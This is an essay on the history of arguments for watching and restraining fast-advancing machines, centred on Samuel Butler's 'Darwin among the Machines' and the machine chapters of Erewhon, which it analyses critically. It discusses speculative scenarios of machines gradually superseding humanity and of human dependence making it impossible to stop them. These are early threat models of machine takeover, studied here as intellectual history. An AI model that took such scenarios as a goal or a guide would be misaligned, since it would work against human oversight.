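# Early arguments for watching and restraining fast-advancing machines

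## Fearing the speed of machines, not the machines

The argument from pace is that people should watch and restrain machines because of how fast the machines are changing, not because of the harm they do now. The English writer Samuel Butler included an early version in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a fictional author says he fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are becoming something else. People have made versions of the argument ever since, about engines, weapons and computers, including in the 2026 calls to pace the development of artificial intelligence.

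Speed here means speed of improvement. The argument applies to a slow, clumsy calculating machine if each new model can do noticeably more than the last, but not to a locomotive that runs at forty miles an hour if next year's locomotive is the same as this year's.

People whose arguments rest on the speed of technical change have asked for two kinds of action, monitoring and restraint. Monitoring means tracking a technology's development to see in time whether to intervene. Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting, pausing or giving up a line of technical development. A person can favour monitoring but oppose restraint.

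### The Luddites and present harm

Most resistance to machinery in early industrial Britain was based instead on the argument from present harm, the claim that people should oppose a machine for what it already does, for example to wages or safety.

The Luddites are the usual example. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in England smashed machinery and set factories on fire in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They wanted better conditions and higher pay. "Luddite" later became a word for anyone who dislikes technology, but *Fearsome Machines* (2017), MIT Technology Review's timeline of the prehistory of AI, calls this a misnomer. It describes the movement as more a class protest than a technological one, and notes that the stocking frames the Luddites broke had been around since the 1600s. Alarm at the speed of change would be an odd motive for attacking a machine that old. This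 point holds best for the framework knitters of the Midlands. Crowds in Yorkshire and Lancashire also attacked newer shearing frames and power looms, but they too were protesting about work and wages that people were already losing.

The workers who lost out were often skilled. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* points out that the automated looms of Basile Bouchon and his successors Vaucanson and Jacquard replaced the intricate skills of master weavers rather than the muscle of porters. Present harm did not have to be financial, either. Writing about the "mechanical age" in 1829, the philosopher Thomas Carlyle granted that industry had left people generally better fed, clothed and housed. He objected to its effect on their minds, in a line quoted by MIT Technology Review: "Men are grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand."

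One way to separate the two arguments is to imagine that all invention stops tomorrow. A knitter whose wages have fallen would still have the same complaint, but someone who argues only from the pace of invention would have none, because the machines would stay as they are. If invention continued but employers compensated every displaced worker and fenced every dangerous shaft, the knitter's complaint would be gone and the argument from pace would be unchanged. People often hold both views, and it takes some care to see which one is behind a given proposal.

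The argument from present harm and the argument from pace also need different evidence. A defender of machinery in the 1850s could answer a complaint about wages with wage figures. In one stocking works, operators had earned five to ten shillings a week on the old machines; ten years later, on a new machine, they earned between ten shillings and a pound for fewer hours of lighter work. A critic who says machines are doing harm now has to dispute such figures or concede at least part of the argument. Someone who argues from pace can accept them all, but can't point to anyone already harmed and has to rely on a trend, which could stop, and a view about where it leads.

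### What people saw by the middle of the century

People in the 1850s could see without statistics that machines were changing. *Men Made by Machinery*, an article in Charles Dickens's weekly magazine *Household Words*, opens with a cotton manufacturer who had recently died. He started his career spinning by hand, then used a machine turned by a donkey and later by a horse. Before his career ended, he had moved to an early steam engine of Thomas Newcomen's type and finally to one of James Watt's improved engines, of five hundred horsepower.

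The manufacturer also thought that, after the trade's first steps, people improved the process only under "the pinch of thread-bare profits," when prices fell, masters and men suffered losses, and the master looked for a cheaper way to produce. If he was right, no one chose the pace of improvement in cotton. It resulted from many separate decisions by people trying to stay in business, which matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to slow it.

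Steam power had meanwhile spread from factories to railways. The line between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, and by 1850 Britain had roughly six thousand miles of track. In 1844 Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore, and news could now travel faster than any train. The contents page of Scientific American's *Vol 2 Issue 16*, from January 1847, shows some of what an ordinary subscriber read in a single week, with items on a telegraph that printed letters, an iron railway bridge and viaduct, patent forges, steel manufacture, guncotton and a brick machine from Cincinnati, and one titled "Constant Miracles".

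In his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Karl Marx called the coming of machinery a "revolution in the means of labour" that transformed the mode of production and with it the relations between people in production. He was judging the depth of the change rather than its speed, which is harder to determine by observation.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the machines closest to those that later raised worries about artificial intelligence. Conscious Entities (2016), a blog on the philosophy of mind, describes them. His Difference Engine was meant to produce mathematical tables without errors, for navigation and other uses. His Analytical Engine would have been the first general-purpose computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published her translation of a description of the Analytical Engine, along with routines for it. She suggested that such a machine might work on things other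 than numbers, and might, for instance, compose music.

Babbage completed neither the Difference Engine nor the Analytical Engine. According to *The Little Engines That Could've*, a history of his machines, he abandoned the first Difference Engine and developed the Analytical Engine mainly between 1834 and 1847, returning to it late in life in the hope of building it. In Sweden, Per Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard finished a simpler difference engine in 1843. The work therefore looked slow to the people doing it. *The Calculating Engine*, an article in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834, defended Babbage against people who thought his delays showed that the machine was impracticable. It argued that improving the steam engine, apart from inventing it, had taken Watt at least twenty years and £50,000.

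Machinery could seem to advance quickly or slowly over the same decades. Readers of the weekly papers saw a new device in every issue, though the person building any one of them might spend half a lifetime on it. Anyone who argues from the pace of change needs to specify whether they mean a single machine or the whole field. Usually they mean the whole field, where many slow projects add up to rapid change.

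### Machines that made machines

Workshops had begun to use machines to cut and shape the parts of other machines, which struck observers as different in kind from the rest of the new industry. In *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator looks at industrial Manchester and asks why anyone should say that the machine does not live, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He calls the sight of "machines making machines" the mystery of mysteries, "a spectacle that fills the mind with curious, and even awful, speculation". "Awful" could still mean awe-inspiring at the time.

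*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, compares the remark with one from a few decades earlier, when the theologian William Paley imagined a watch that could produce other watches and could still treat this as an "unexpected property". By the 1840s the idea was less far-fetched, and the chapter finds more anxiety in the writing of the time about where it might lead. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), likewise describe a worry about the long-term consequences of mechanisation, as distinct from the Luddites' worry about their immediate wages.

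Disraeli's narrator names no danger and proposes nothing. The machines he saw in Manchester were not reproducing themselves, since people designed, set up and ran every step. The argument from pace can still use his observation, though Disraeli did not make that argument himself. If better tools make better machines, and some of those machines are tools, then each round of improvement helps with the next, and improvement might speed up.

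Three years later, in 1847, an American editor came nearer to a prediction. Richard Thornton ran the *Primitive Expounder*, a periodical of the Universalist Church, a Protestant denomination. *Some Michigan vital records, arranged by counties* (2004) lists it as the *Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, of Jackson and Ann Arbor, Michigan. That year it carried a short item under the exclamation "A Thinking Machine!" The item passed on a report from the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, who on the way to Cincinnati had met a man exhibiting a calculator. The user turned the machinery to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and the operator assured his audience that it was equally useful for fractions and higher mathematics.

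The *Advocate*'s editor thought that if schools adopted such machines, so that a scholar could "grind out the solution of a problem" without mental effort, the injury would be incalculable. Thornton then seems to add a comment of his own, asking whether such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, which gives the reference as volume 4, page 281, presents both comments as Thornton's, but in the fuller text the first is plainly a report of the other editor's opinion.

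The schoolroom objection concerns harm from the machine as it stood. Thornton's question, like the argument from pace, is about the machine's successors, but it concerns self-improvement more than speed. He gives no rate or date and asks for no action. Self-improvement and speed are easy to confuse, but a machine might improve itself slowly, over centuries, and machines might improve very fast with people doing all of the work, as they did in 1847. Self-improvement is one possible cause of great speed, and it became an important one in twentieth-century arguments. It is hard to tell how seriously Thornton meant the question, since the item is only a few sentences long and has the tone of a joke about a travelling showman.

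### Boats, species and natural selection

In 1859 Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* gave people a new way to think about unplanned change. Its central idea is natural selection. Members of a species differ slightly, and offspring tend to inherit the differences. More are born than can survive. Those better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring, so useful differences become common and others disappear. Over very many generations, one species can turn into another, or into several.

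Darwin had seen the most advanced machinery of his day. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that, not long after his voyage on the *Beagle*, he went to one of Babbage's London parties and watched a demonstration of the Difference Engine. The comparison between species and machines came from his American friend, the botanist Asa Gray, who reviewed the *Origin* across three issues of *The Atlantic*. In the first, in July 1860, Gray used boats as his example.

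Gray wrote that a man alters his boat from time to time, by fitting a new rig or rudder, and that this corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender, the variations would doubtless be propagated", much as breeders propagate variations in cattle. Old boats wear out or sink. People pick the best sort for each use and improve it further, until the first simple boat has given rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. The in-between forms, which suit no single purpose so well, drop out of use and correspond to extinct species. *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls this perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology.

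Gray used boats to explain species. Butler, in a newspaper letter of 1863 and then in *Erewhon*, reversed the comparison and used species to think about machines. The reversed comparison supports an argument from pace in three ways. First, it treats machines as a population with a history, so we can ask where they are heading as well as what any one of them does. Second, it gives us no reason to think that the present forms are the last. Third, it lets us compare the speed of mechanical change with that of species, because animals and plants change over immense periods, while the cotton manufacturer had seen his machinery change four or five times.

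Boats do not have offspring, an obvious gap in the comparison that Gray marked with the word "if". Shipwrights copy them and sailors deliberately choose among them, which makes the process closer to cattle breeding than to natural selection. If people do the choosing, they can presumably choose otherwise, so restraint is at least possible. But each person chooses one boat for one use, and no one chooses how boats in general develop.

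Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion society in Cambridge. It described a device of wheels and bands that could learn. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so that later the movement of one would tend to move the other. Marshall added that such a machine might make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best able to supply themselves with fuel would run longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation" with no living thing involved. The idea of evolving machines did not alarm Marshall or lead him to call for watching or stopping them. He wanted to find out how much of the mind mechanism could explain. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

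The timeline in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which collects early arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, starts with Butler in 1863 and leaves out Disraeli, Thornton and Gray. This is reasonable for its purpose. Disraeli expressed wonder, Thornton described a self-improving machine and Gray drew the analogy with species, but none of them said that anything should be done.

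### Three questions for every case

People who say machines are advancing fast may mean their number, their power, the range of things they can do, or the rate at which new ones replace old ones, and these can change at different speeds. A count over several decades is stronger evidence than an impression from the newspapers, but a count of machines, for example, doesn't measure their power.

Waiting until machines cause harm has advantages, since by then people know what the harm is and whom it affects. Anyone who argues for acting earlier because machines are advancing quickly therefore needs to explain why waiting would be worse. For instance, people may by then depend on the machines too heavily to give them up, or the change may be over before a government can respond.

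People who feared the speed of machines had to say exactly what should be done. A committee that publishes reports on new inventions, a six-month halt and the destruction of every engine in the country are very different proposals, and an argument that justifies the committee may fall far short of justifying the other two. Some who saw the same speed concluded that restraint would be useless or would do more damage than the machines, but they also had to say what should be done.

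## Samuel Butler's argument, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler was twenty-seven and running a sheep station in New Zealand when he first wrote about machines overtaking people. He was a clergyman's son and a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated in 1859 instead of entering the Church, and according to *Babbage Meets Darwin* he got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he rewrote and enlarged the letter for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in 1865, and again for the novel, which came out at the end of March 1872. The argument about machines was already in that first edition. Butler added two chapters in 1901, which Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, traces to his later theory of inherited memory.

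The argument fills three chapters, in which an English traveller translates parts of an old treatise from Erewhon, an imaginary country that has given up most of its machinery. The "I" of the treatise is therefore a fictional author, and Butler may not have agreed with him. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, quotes a letter in which Butler told Darwin he had first developed the idea for fun. Readers can still check the steps of the argument, whether or not Butler meant it seriously.

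### The letter of 1863

The letter, in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, begins with the daily improvement of mechanical appliances, which its readers were proud of. Cellarius compares the simplest machines, such as the lever, the wedge and the screw, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He contrasts the "gigantic strides" between them with the slow progress of animals and plants, and asks where the movement is heading.

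Butler treats machines as a new kingdom beside the animal and the vegetable. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things, as in Asa Gray's example of boats. Butler considers the machines of 1863 only early forms. He says people add daily to their "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will one day be to machines what intellect has been to people. He predicts that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

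Cellarius makes this sound rather pleasant. The machines would feel no jealousy or avarice. People would be to them what horses and dogs are to people now, and would probably live better than in their present "wild state". The machines would have good reason to treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and help with breeding. Without rebutting any of this, he then remarks that more men every day spend their lives tending machines, calls the outcome "simply a question of time" and demands "war to the death". He wants people to destroy every machine of every sort. He takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that "the mischief is already done" and that people are already slaves.

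That last move treats either answer from the reader as support, but its logic is poor. People can't give up farming either, and few would call that servitude. Being unable to give something up shows dependence, and it takes a further argument to show that the dependence is servitude. Still, the move contains the idea Butler developed most over the next nine years, that there may be a point after which people can no longer give up machines. Speed plays a smaller part in the letter. It leads Cellarius to ask where machines are going, but he doesn't infer a deadline from it.

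### A thousand years against twenty million

The treatise in *The Book of the Machines* opens with an argument about consciousness. It describes an imaginary observer looking at the earth when it was a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust. If the observer knew no physical science, he would have denied that anything conscious could ever come of it, and he would have been wrong. Our failure to see how a machine could become conscious is therefore weak evidence that none ever will.

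Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, goes through the treatise step by step and objects that this step denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that natural processes work in the same way at all times. The objection seems too strong. A thing can appear for the first time under unchanged laws, as the first ice did on a cooling planet. The step shows only that nobody can rule out conscious machines, and gives no estimate of how likely they are.

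The author goes on to say that "there is no security" in the fact that machines have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has not much either. He assumes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and points to how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. If the world lasts another twenty million years, he asks, what will they not become? He suggests that it would be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud" and forbid them further progress.

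A thousand years is one twenty-thousandth of twenty million. If the whole history of conscious life took a single day, the thousand years of machines would fill about the last four seconds. The author doesn't say how to measure an advance, and there is no obvious unit for comparing the step from mollusc to man with the step from waterwheel to steam engine. But he doesn't need a very precise measure. If machines have covered more than one twenty-thousandth of the distance that living things covered in the full period, they have moved faster on average. That is a low threshold, and modern dates make it lower. Animals have existed for more than five hundred million years, which reduces the fraction to less than one five-hundred-thousandth.

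The figures cannot show that the rate will last, and a thousand years is a very short period from which to project twenty million. In the second chapter, *The Machines*, the author deals with one version of this worry, the objection that the steam engine has already reached its final form in its main features. He grants that the piston, the cylinder and the flywheel may survive for ages, but replies that people share hearts, veins and eyes with many lower animals and have still far surpassed them in skill. This is a fair answer to the claim that a fixed basic plan prevents progress, but it gives no reason to think that progress will continue.

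The long future also complicates an argument about speed, because in twenty million years machines could advance very far even at a modest pace. Their speed matters only in comparison with that of people, and the author makes this comparison. He says that "we cannot calculate on any corresponding advance" in human intellect or strength to match the future development of machines. The human body took many millions of years of chance and change to reach its present shape, and it never advanced at anything like the machines' rate. He calls this difference in speed "the most alarming feature in the case". He also would not rely on people's moral influence to keep machines in order, because he doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

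This leads him to the passage later readers quote most, in which he says he fears no existing machine but "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He says this advance should be "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it" ("jealously" here means vigilantly). He then asks whether this requires destroying the more advanced machines in use, though he admits they are harmless in themselves.

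This is almost purely an argument from pace, and Butler uses it to call for both monitoring and restraint. But he never explains how the monitoring would work, who would do it, or what signs they would look for. All his practical detail is about restraint.

### Engines that eat and breed

The rapid advance of machines matters to the argument only if they show some trace of life, so the author looks for beginnings of it, and finds them partly by lowering the standard. One kind of plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain or a bit of stick. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots crawling towards the window. The author argues that conscious machines are possible whether or not such behaviour involves consciousness. If it does, the workings of the higher machines may involve some too. If it doesn't, then on the theory of evolution people descend from things that had no consciousness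 at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. Atmore reads the potato as a deliberately absurd parody of people who infer a conscious purpose from purposeful behaviour.

The mechanical evidence is stronger. The final chapter, also headed *The Machines*, describes devices that steam engines already had. An engine could supply itself with oil, and its governor controlled its speed by admitting less steam as it ran faster. The author observes that people keep the improvements that help engines cope with emergencies, so engines become better protected against accidents over time. One locomotive could also signal another by whistling, but the second moved out of the way only because its driver heard the whistle. The author expects that machines will eventually hear such signals themselves.

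Butler was more impressed by how machines feed. A plough or a spade, he says, must "eat through man's stomach", because the energy that moves it comes from the food of a person or a horse. A steam engine burns its own fuel and so has a stomach of its own, which he treats as a great step towards life. People must bring the coal, but that is no objection, since people cannot create energy either and live on what they eat. Still, the engine of 1872 could not find its own fuel and needed a stoker to shovel it in.

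Some of the author's acquaintances object that machines have no reproductive system. He grants that two steam engines will never produce young together. But red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of it, and people may be part of the reproductive system of machines. To the objection that a thimble-making machine was not made by a thimble, he answers that a butterfly lays an egg, not another butterfly, and that many ants and bees never breed at all. He describes a complicated machine as "a city or society", with separate breeders for each of its parts.

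*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* singles out this idea of collective reproduction, in which a varied population of machines produces more machines although none copies itself. It fits the Manchester workshops that Disraeli's narrator had marvelled at.

The bee comparison fails on the question of restraint because an engineer, unlike a bee pollinating clover, knows what he is doing and can decide to stop. The author partly admits this difference when he writes that man devotes himself to breeding better machines because he "at present believes that his interest lies in that direction". People might change their minds, but to show why they probably wouldn't, he turns to what machines had already done to the people who used them.

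### Why delay makes stopping harder

Butler's second argument is that the longer people depend on machines, the more harm it would do to stop them. He asks the reader to imagine people losing every machine at once, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all food made with the help of machines. He says the human race would be "extinct in six weeks", apart from a few stragglers. The example is vivid but proves little about steam, because the list includes nearly everything people have ever made.

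His example of population is better. Reliance on steam had allowed people to multiply. Suddenly withdrawing it would not return them to their earlier position, because there were now more of them to feed. It would be as though the population had doubled overnight with no extra food. Great Britain's population had in fact roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, though steam was only one of the causes.

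Competition keeps the process going. The author writes as if machines rewarded and punished people, saying that they do not mind a man destroying a whole race of them if he puts a better one in its place, but that he suffers if he neglects them, uses inferior ones or fails to invent. In literal terms, the author is describing a market, where the manufacturer who installs the newer engine undersells the one who keeps the old, and the loser "is left behind in the race of competition". The cotton master in *Household Words* had made much the same point about thread-bare profits.

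An owner with doubts about machinery can therefore do little alone. If he gives up his engines, he loses his trade to a rival who kept them, so every owner carries on, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Economists now call this a collective action problem. The author doesn't state it in general terms, but his remedy suits it, because he expects "the country" to resolve on a halt and does not ask individual owners to make a sacrifice. He overlooks that countries also compete, and that a nation that scrapped its engines would have neighbours that kept theirs.

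Atmore finds "the nub of the Erewhonian case" in how the dependence between people and machines changes. They begin as parasites useful to each other, but people come to rely on machines more while machines need people less, until people survive only because the machines tolerate them.

The author admits that rebelling now would cause "infinite suffering", but he asks what things will come to if people put it off. For this to justify acting at once, the suffering caused by rebelling has to grow faster with delay than the benefits people enjoy while they wait. He says little about those benefits, conceding only that, "from a low materialistic point of view", those who use machines most seem to thrive best. Yet the benefits included food for all the extra people he has just described, which is hard to dismiss as low materialism.

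He also considers only a sudden withdrawal of steam. If people gave it up over several generations, as other sources of food and power allowed, fewer would starve. But competing owners would have to keep to an agreement for all that time, and his account of competition gives reason to doubt that they could.

Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, draws a more radical conclusion from the same chapters. In those chapters, the author calls man's very soul "a machine-made thing" and says that machines make man as much as man makes them. If this is true, a society without technology might no longer be human, and the rebellion would destroy the humanity it set out to save. This is a much smaller difficulty for someone who wants to abolish steam engines than for someone who wants to abolish all tools, since people were recognisably human before they had steam engines.

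### Servants, drivers and contented slaves

The most common objection to this argument was that machines are servants. They exist because they are useful, people scrap them when they are not, and the steam engine is only a more economical horse. The author replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He points to the stokers, colliers, coal merchants and ships' crews who spend their working lives supplying engines, and asks whether more men already tend machinery than tend other men.

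A critic could answer that the stoker serves the railway company, which pays him and takes the profit, while the engine gains nothing from his labour. The author's reply works only if the company's directors cannot give up the engine either, and he has to rely on competition to show that. The machine is then a "master" in the sense that nobody involved is free to do without it, whether or not it gives orders.

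Others granted that the steam engine had strength but denied that it had a will. The author answers that people have no will of the relevant kind either. An engine driver can stop the train whenever he wants, but he only wants to stop where other people have told him to or when something blocks the line. He obeys because his employers provide him with food and warmth, and without food and warmth he will stop driving, just as the engine will stop running. What a man does at any moment depends on his constitution and on everything that has acted on him. Atmore notices that this contradicts an earlier passage, in which machines can turn "churlish" and refuse to work, as though they at least had a choice.

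The author also foresees the objection that determinism makes any campaign against machines pointless because the future is fixed, and answers it well. People make an effort because they trust that causes have regular effects, and their efforts are among the causes. For example, nobody would throw water on a burning house if the action of water on fire were uncertain.

The treatise is less convincing against those who would be content to live under machines. Butler had made their case himself in 1863, writing as Cellarius. In 1872 he gives it, in places almost word for word, to opponents whom the treatise rejects. These opponents say that people would be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are now, that the machines would treat them kindly because they needed them, and that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that offers better food and clothing at a lower price.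 They think it absurd to be jealous of one's benefactors.

The author answers that he has "nothing in common" with people who can argue like this. He shrinks from the idea that anything could ever surpass his race, just as he would from believing that his remotest ancestors were not human. This reply expresses a feeling, and it also contradicts his earlier reasoning, which relied on evolution and the descent of people from things without consciousness. He does not answer his opponents on the question of welfare.

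The author had a better reply available but never made it. The people he was answering said that man would be safe only "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". The treatise has spent two chapters arguing that machines need people less and less, since they have begun to feed and regulate themselves and may one day hear and breed without help. If that trend continued, machines would lose their reason to treat people kindly.

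### Rapid change that nobody notices

The treatise says that machines are progressing extraordinarily fast, but that humans will lose their supremacy too gradually to notice. The words "so gradual will be the change" come from opponents who would accept the change, but the author agrees that it will be gradual. He writes that the servant becomes master by "imperceptible approaches", and warns of people being "gradually superseded" by their creations.

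The two descriptions are consistent if each is read on its own timescale. The author writes of what a hundred thousand years of accumulated progress will bring, which is half of one per cent of his twenty million years. The change would be abrupt by the standards of evolution, but it would span about four thousand human generations, and each would see only a tiny part of it. The shift in the balance of power is also harder to see than the machines themselves. A cotton master could see new engines arriving in his mill more easily than he could see the moment at which he became unable to run it without them.

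This makes the author's argument consistent, but it weakens speed as a reason for alarm. A change can be very fast compared with the evolution of molluscs and still leave a parliament thousands of years to discuss it. If people fail to respond, it will be because they did not notice the change or did not want to act, not because they ran out of time.

The same difficulty appears in the dates. The contented opponents say that the revolution will hardly come "in ten thousand years, or ten times that", and ask whether it is wise to worry about anything so remote. Their upper figure matches the author's own estimate, since he allows another hundred thousand years, or perhaps twenty thousand, for machines to develop a simpler and better-organised reproductive system. He doesn't dispute their timetable, but he wants action immediately.

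The case for acting early rests on people's dependence on machines. If machines improved at tremendous speed but nobody came to need them, people could watch them for centuries and switch them off when they began to look dangerous, provided that someone was paying attention. If machines improved slowly while the population living on them grew every year, each generation would find stopping harder than the last had, and the sensible time to stop would be early, even if the danger lay ten thousand years away. The word "still" is the important one in "checked while we can still check it" because, on the treatise's account, dependence would end people's chance to stop the machines long before any machine was clever enough to end it.

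Speed is secondary in this argument. It makes the distant outcome worth worrying about, because machines that improved more slowly might never overtake people. It also increases dependence, since each improvement gives owners a new reason to adopt machines and a further disadvantage if they refuse. Speed would be a separate reason for urgency if machines could change faster than people could react, but Butler's author does not argue this. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good came closer to arguing it in the twentieth century.

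### Destroying every machine, or the last three centuries of them

Cellarius wanted every machine destroyed. He proposed to "go back to the primeval condition of the race", and made the impossibility of doing so part of his case. By 1872 Butler treated this impossibility as a limit on what anyone could sensibly propose. "The Book of the Machines" stops short of recommending "the complete annihilation of machinery", because people without any machines would die within weeks. It calls for destroying as many machines as the country can possibly dispense with, and finally proposes stopping all further mechanical progress at once and destroying every improvement of the last three hundred years.

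Applied in England in 1872, a three-century cutoff would have removed the steam engine, the railway, the telegraph, the power loom and even the stocking frame that the Luddites had broken. It would have left the plough, the windmill and the printing press. Officials can apply such a rule without judging the danger of each machine, and owners can't argue for exceptions. But the rule is crude. It would remove a harmless new pump and keep an old cannon, because an invention's age is a poor guide to whether machines developed from it will be dangerous.

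Destroying existing machines is also more than the argument from pace requires. If existing machines are harmless and only their rapid change is frightening, a ban on new improvements would be enough. The author had suggested such a ban when he spoke of forbidding machines further progress. It would leave the engines running and the population fed, and would cause far less than the "much present suffering" he accepts. To justify destroying engines that already exist, he needs the argument from dependence, according to which they are a danger even if they never improve, because people who rely on them may be unable to enforce the ban.

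He presents three hundred years as a compromise. He would have preferred to destroy another two hundred years of improvements, but is willing to sacrifice his "individual convictions". He gives no reason for choosing three centuries over two, except to say that less would be insufficient.

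## How Erewhon stopped its machines, and whether Butler meant it

The Erewhonians largely did what the treatise asked. In Project Gutenberg's text of the novel, the traveller pieces the story together from what people tell him. One chapter puts the revolution about four hundred years before his visit, another about five hundred. At the time of the revolution, Erewhon's machinery was ahead of Victorian England's and "advancing with prodigious rapidity". The treatise persuaded the country, its supporters won a civil war, and the law has forbidden all improvements and inventions ever since. A novel can't show what a real ban would do, because the novelist decides how it ends. But Butler considered some practical questions that the treatise leaves out, such as how people would agree on a date and how they would make the ban last.

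### A date set by a mangle

The treatise had proposed a cut-off of three hundred years, but the Erewhonians settled on 271. According to *The Machines*, they spent several years arguing over a kind of mangle, a roller machine for pressing laundry that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled it dangerous, and it was just recent enough to fall within the 271-year limit.

The Erewhonians chose their age limit by arguing over whether to keep one machine, the mangle, although an age limit is supposed to save people from judging machines one at a time. A limit of 300 years would also have removed the mangle, so presumably some people wanted a shorter limit that would spare it, and 271 years was about the shortest that would still remove it. Butler doesn't say who argued for what, but the number has nothing to do with when machines became dangerous.

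An arbitrary limit can still be useful. This one lasted for centuries, and the traveller reports no harm from the extra twenty-nine years' worth of machines that it spared. The time spent choosing it is more worrying, because the country argued for years over whether to keep a laundry machine while machines were advancing at prodigious speed. The delay mattered little in Erewhon, where even the treatise expected the danger to take many thousands of years. If the danger had been five years away, the negotiations could have lasted longer than the time left to act.

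The quarrel over the mangle was about machines that already existed. Only the ban on new inventions addresses how fast machines advance, and Butler doesn't say whether that ban alone would have started a war.

### New weapons to end invention

The civil war lasted many years and, the traveller hears, halved the population. The treatise predicted suffering from the loss of steam power, but it did not mention that the other party, who called themselves machinists, might take up arms.

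Their opponents, the anti-machinists, used machines to win the war. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, who taught at Erewhon's Colleges of Unreason, insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war, and the fighting led to several new weapons. Despite the professors' joke titles, their advice was sound, because an army that gave up modern weapons on principle would probably have lost to one that kept them, just as the manufacturer in the treatise loses his trade if he alone gives up his engines.

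When the anti-machinists won, they had the best weapons in the country and a law that required them to give those weapons up. They evidently obeyed, since the traveller sees people shooting at birds with crossbows and finds gunpowder unknown, or at least unused. Butler never explains how anyone persuaded a victorious army to disarm, though this may be the hardest step.

The same professors also argued against carrying the new principles to their "legitimate conclusions", and the traveller believes that without these professors the victors would have left no mechanical appliances at all. If he is right, the country survived because it applied its principles inconsistently, since even according to the treatise people could not live without any machines.

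### How the ban lasted

The winners wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and every book on mechanics. The law then treated inventing as a case of typhus fever, which is among the worst crimes in Erewhon, where courts punish people for being ill.

By the time of the traveller's visit, nobody broke this law, so the authorities could forgive him for carrying a watch. They put it in a museum.

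Burning the books was less effective. About two hundred years before the visit, when feelings had cooled, scholars began to search for fragments and hidden machines. They wrote many treatises on what each machine had done, and recovered almost all of the old uses. Erewhon therefore has much of the knowledge again, and specimens to copy, but nobody wants to use them. Such a ban needs hardly any policing, but it would be hard to maintain once people found a reason to want engines.

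Erewhon could stop its machines without worrying about rivals because mountains separated it from other countries, but the traveller might have given it one. As Atmore recounts the ending, he escapes in a balloon and tries to raise money in England for a mission to convert the Erewhonians. He also suggests shipping them to the sugar districts of Queensland as indentured labourers. Armed with crossbows, the Erewhonians could have done little to resist the people sent to collect them.

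It is hard to say whether the ban did more good than harm. The traveller finds a healthy, hardy people and very well-kept fields, but half of an earlier population had died. The ban's benefit depends on whether machines would have overtaken people, which the Erewhonians could not find out after stopping them. The ban had also lasted only five centuries, a short time compared with the hundred thousand years the treatise considered.

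### Machines as limbs

The novel describes only one serious attempt to answer the treatise. Its writer says that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, which makes man a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

Butler had already argued this in "Lucubratio Ebria" ("drunken meditation", in Kerrigan's translation), which the Christchurch *Press* printed on 29 July 1865. He wrote that it is a mistake to treat machines as separate beings and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind", as "a previous correspondent of this paper" had done. That correspondent was Butler, writing as Cellarius. The London *Reasoner* had printed an enlarged version of the Cellarius letter four weeks earlier, so he published both sides of the argument in July 1865.

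According to the reply, machines are human limbs, not a separate population with a future of their own, so they can no more overtake people than a man's legs can overtake him. Any advance in machinery also counts as an advance in people, which removes the treatise's greatest cause for alarm, that machines are advancing faster than people.

But the reply, "Lucubratio Ebria", also treats the advance as fast. It says that man's physical position relative to the elements around him changes more with every century, and that without mechanical limbs he would have advanced "no faster than other animals advance". It calls him a "shifting basis" on which no settled habits or civilisation can rest. One could argue from this that if people's powers grow every century while their judgement and laws change slowly, they may have good reason to watch those powers, whoever the powers belong to. Butler didn't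 make that argument, and used the point mainly to explain why people differ from bees, whose way of life hardly seems to change.

The writer who replies does see one serious danger. He fears that machines will make people so equal in power that the physically weak will survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body is a useless remnant. He also says that only millionaires have a full set of limbs. A banker can send a message across the country in a second, while a poor man waits days or weeks for the same news. Butler is making fun of the rich here, but fast-improving machines really could leave some people far behind others, even if no machine ever overtook anyone.

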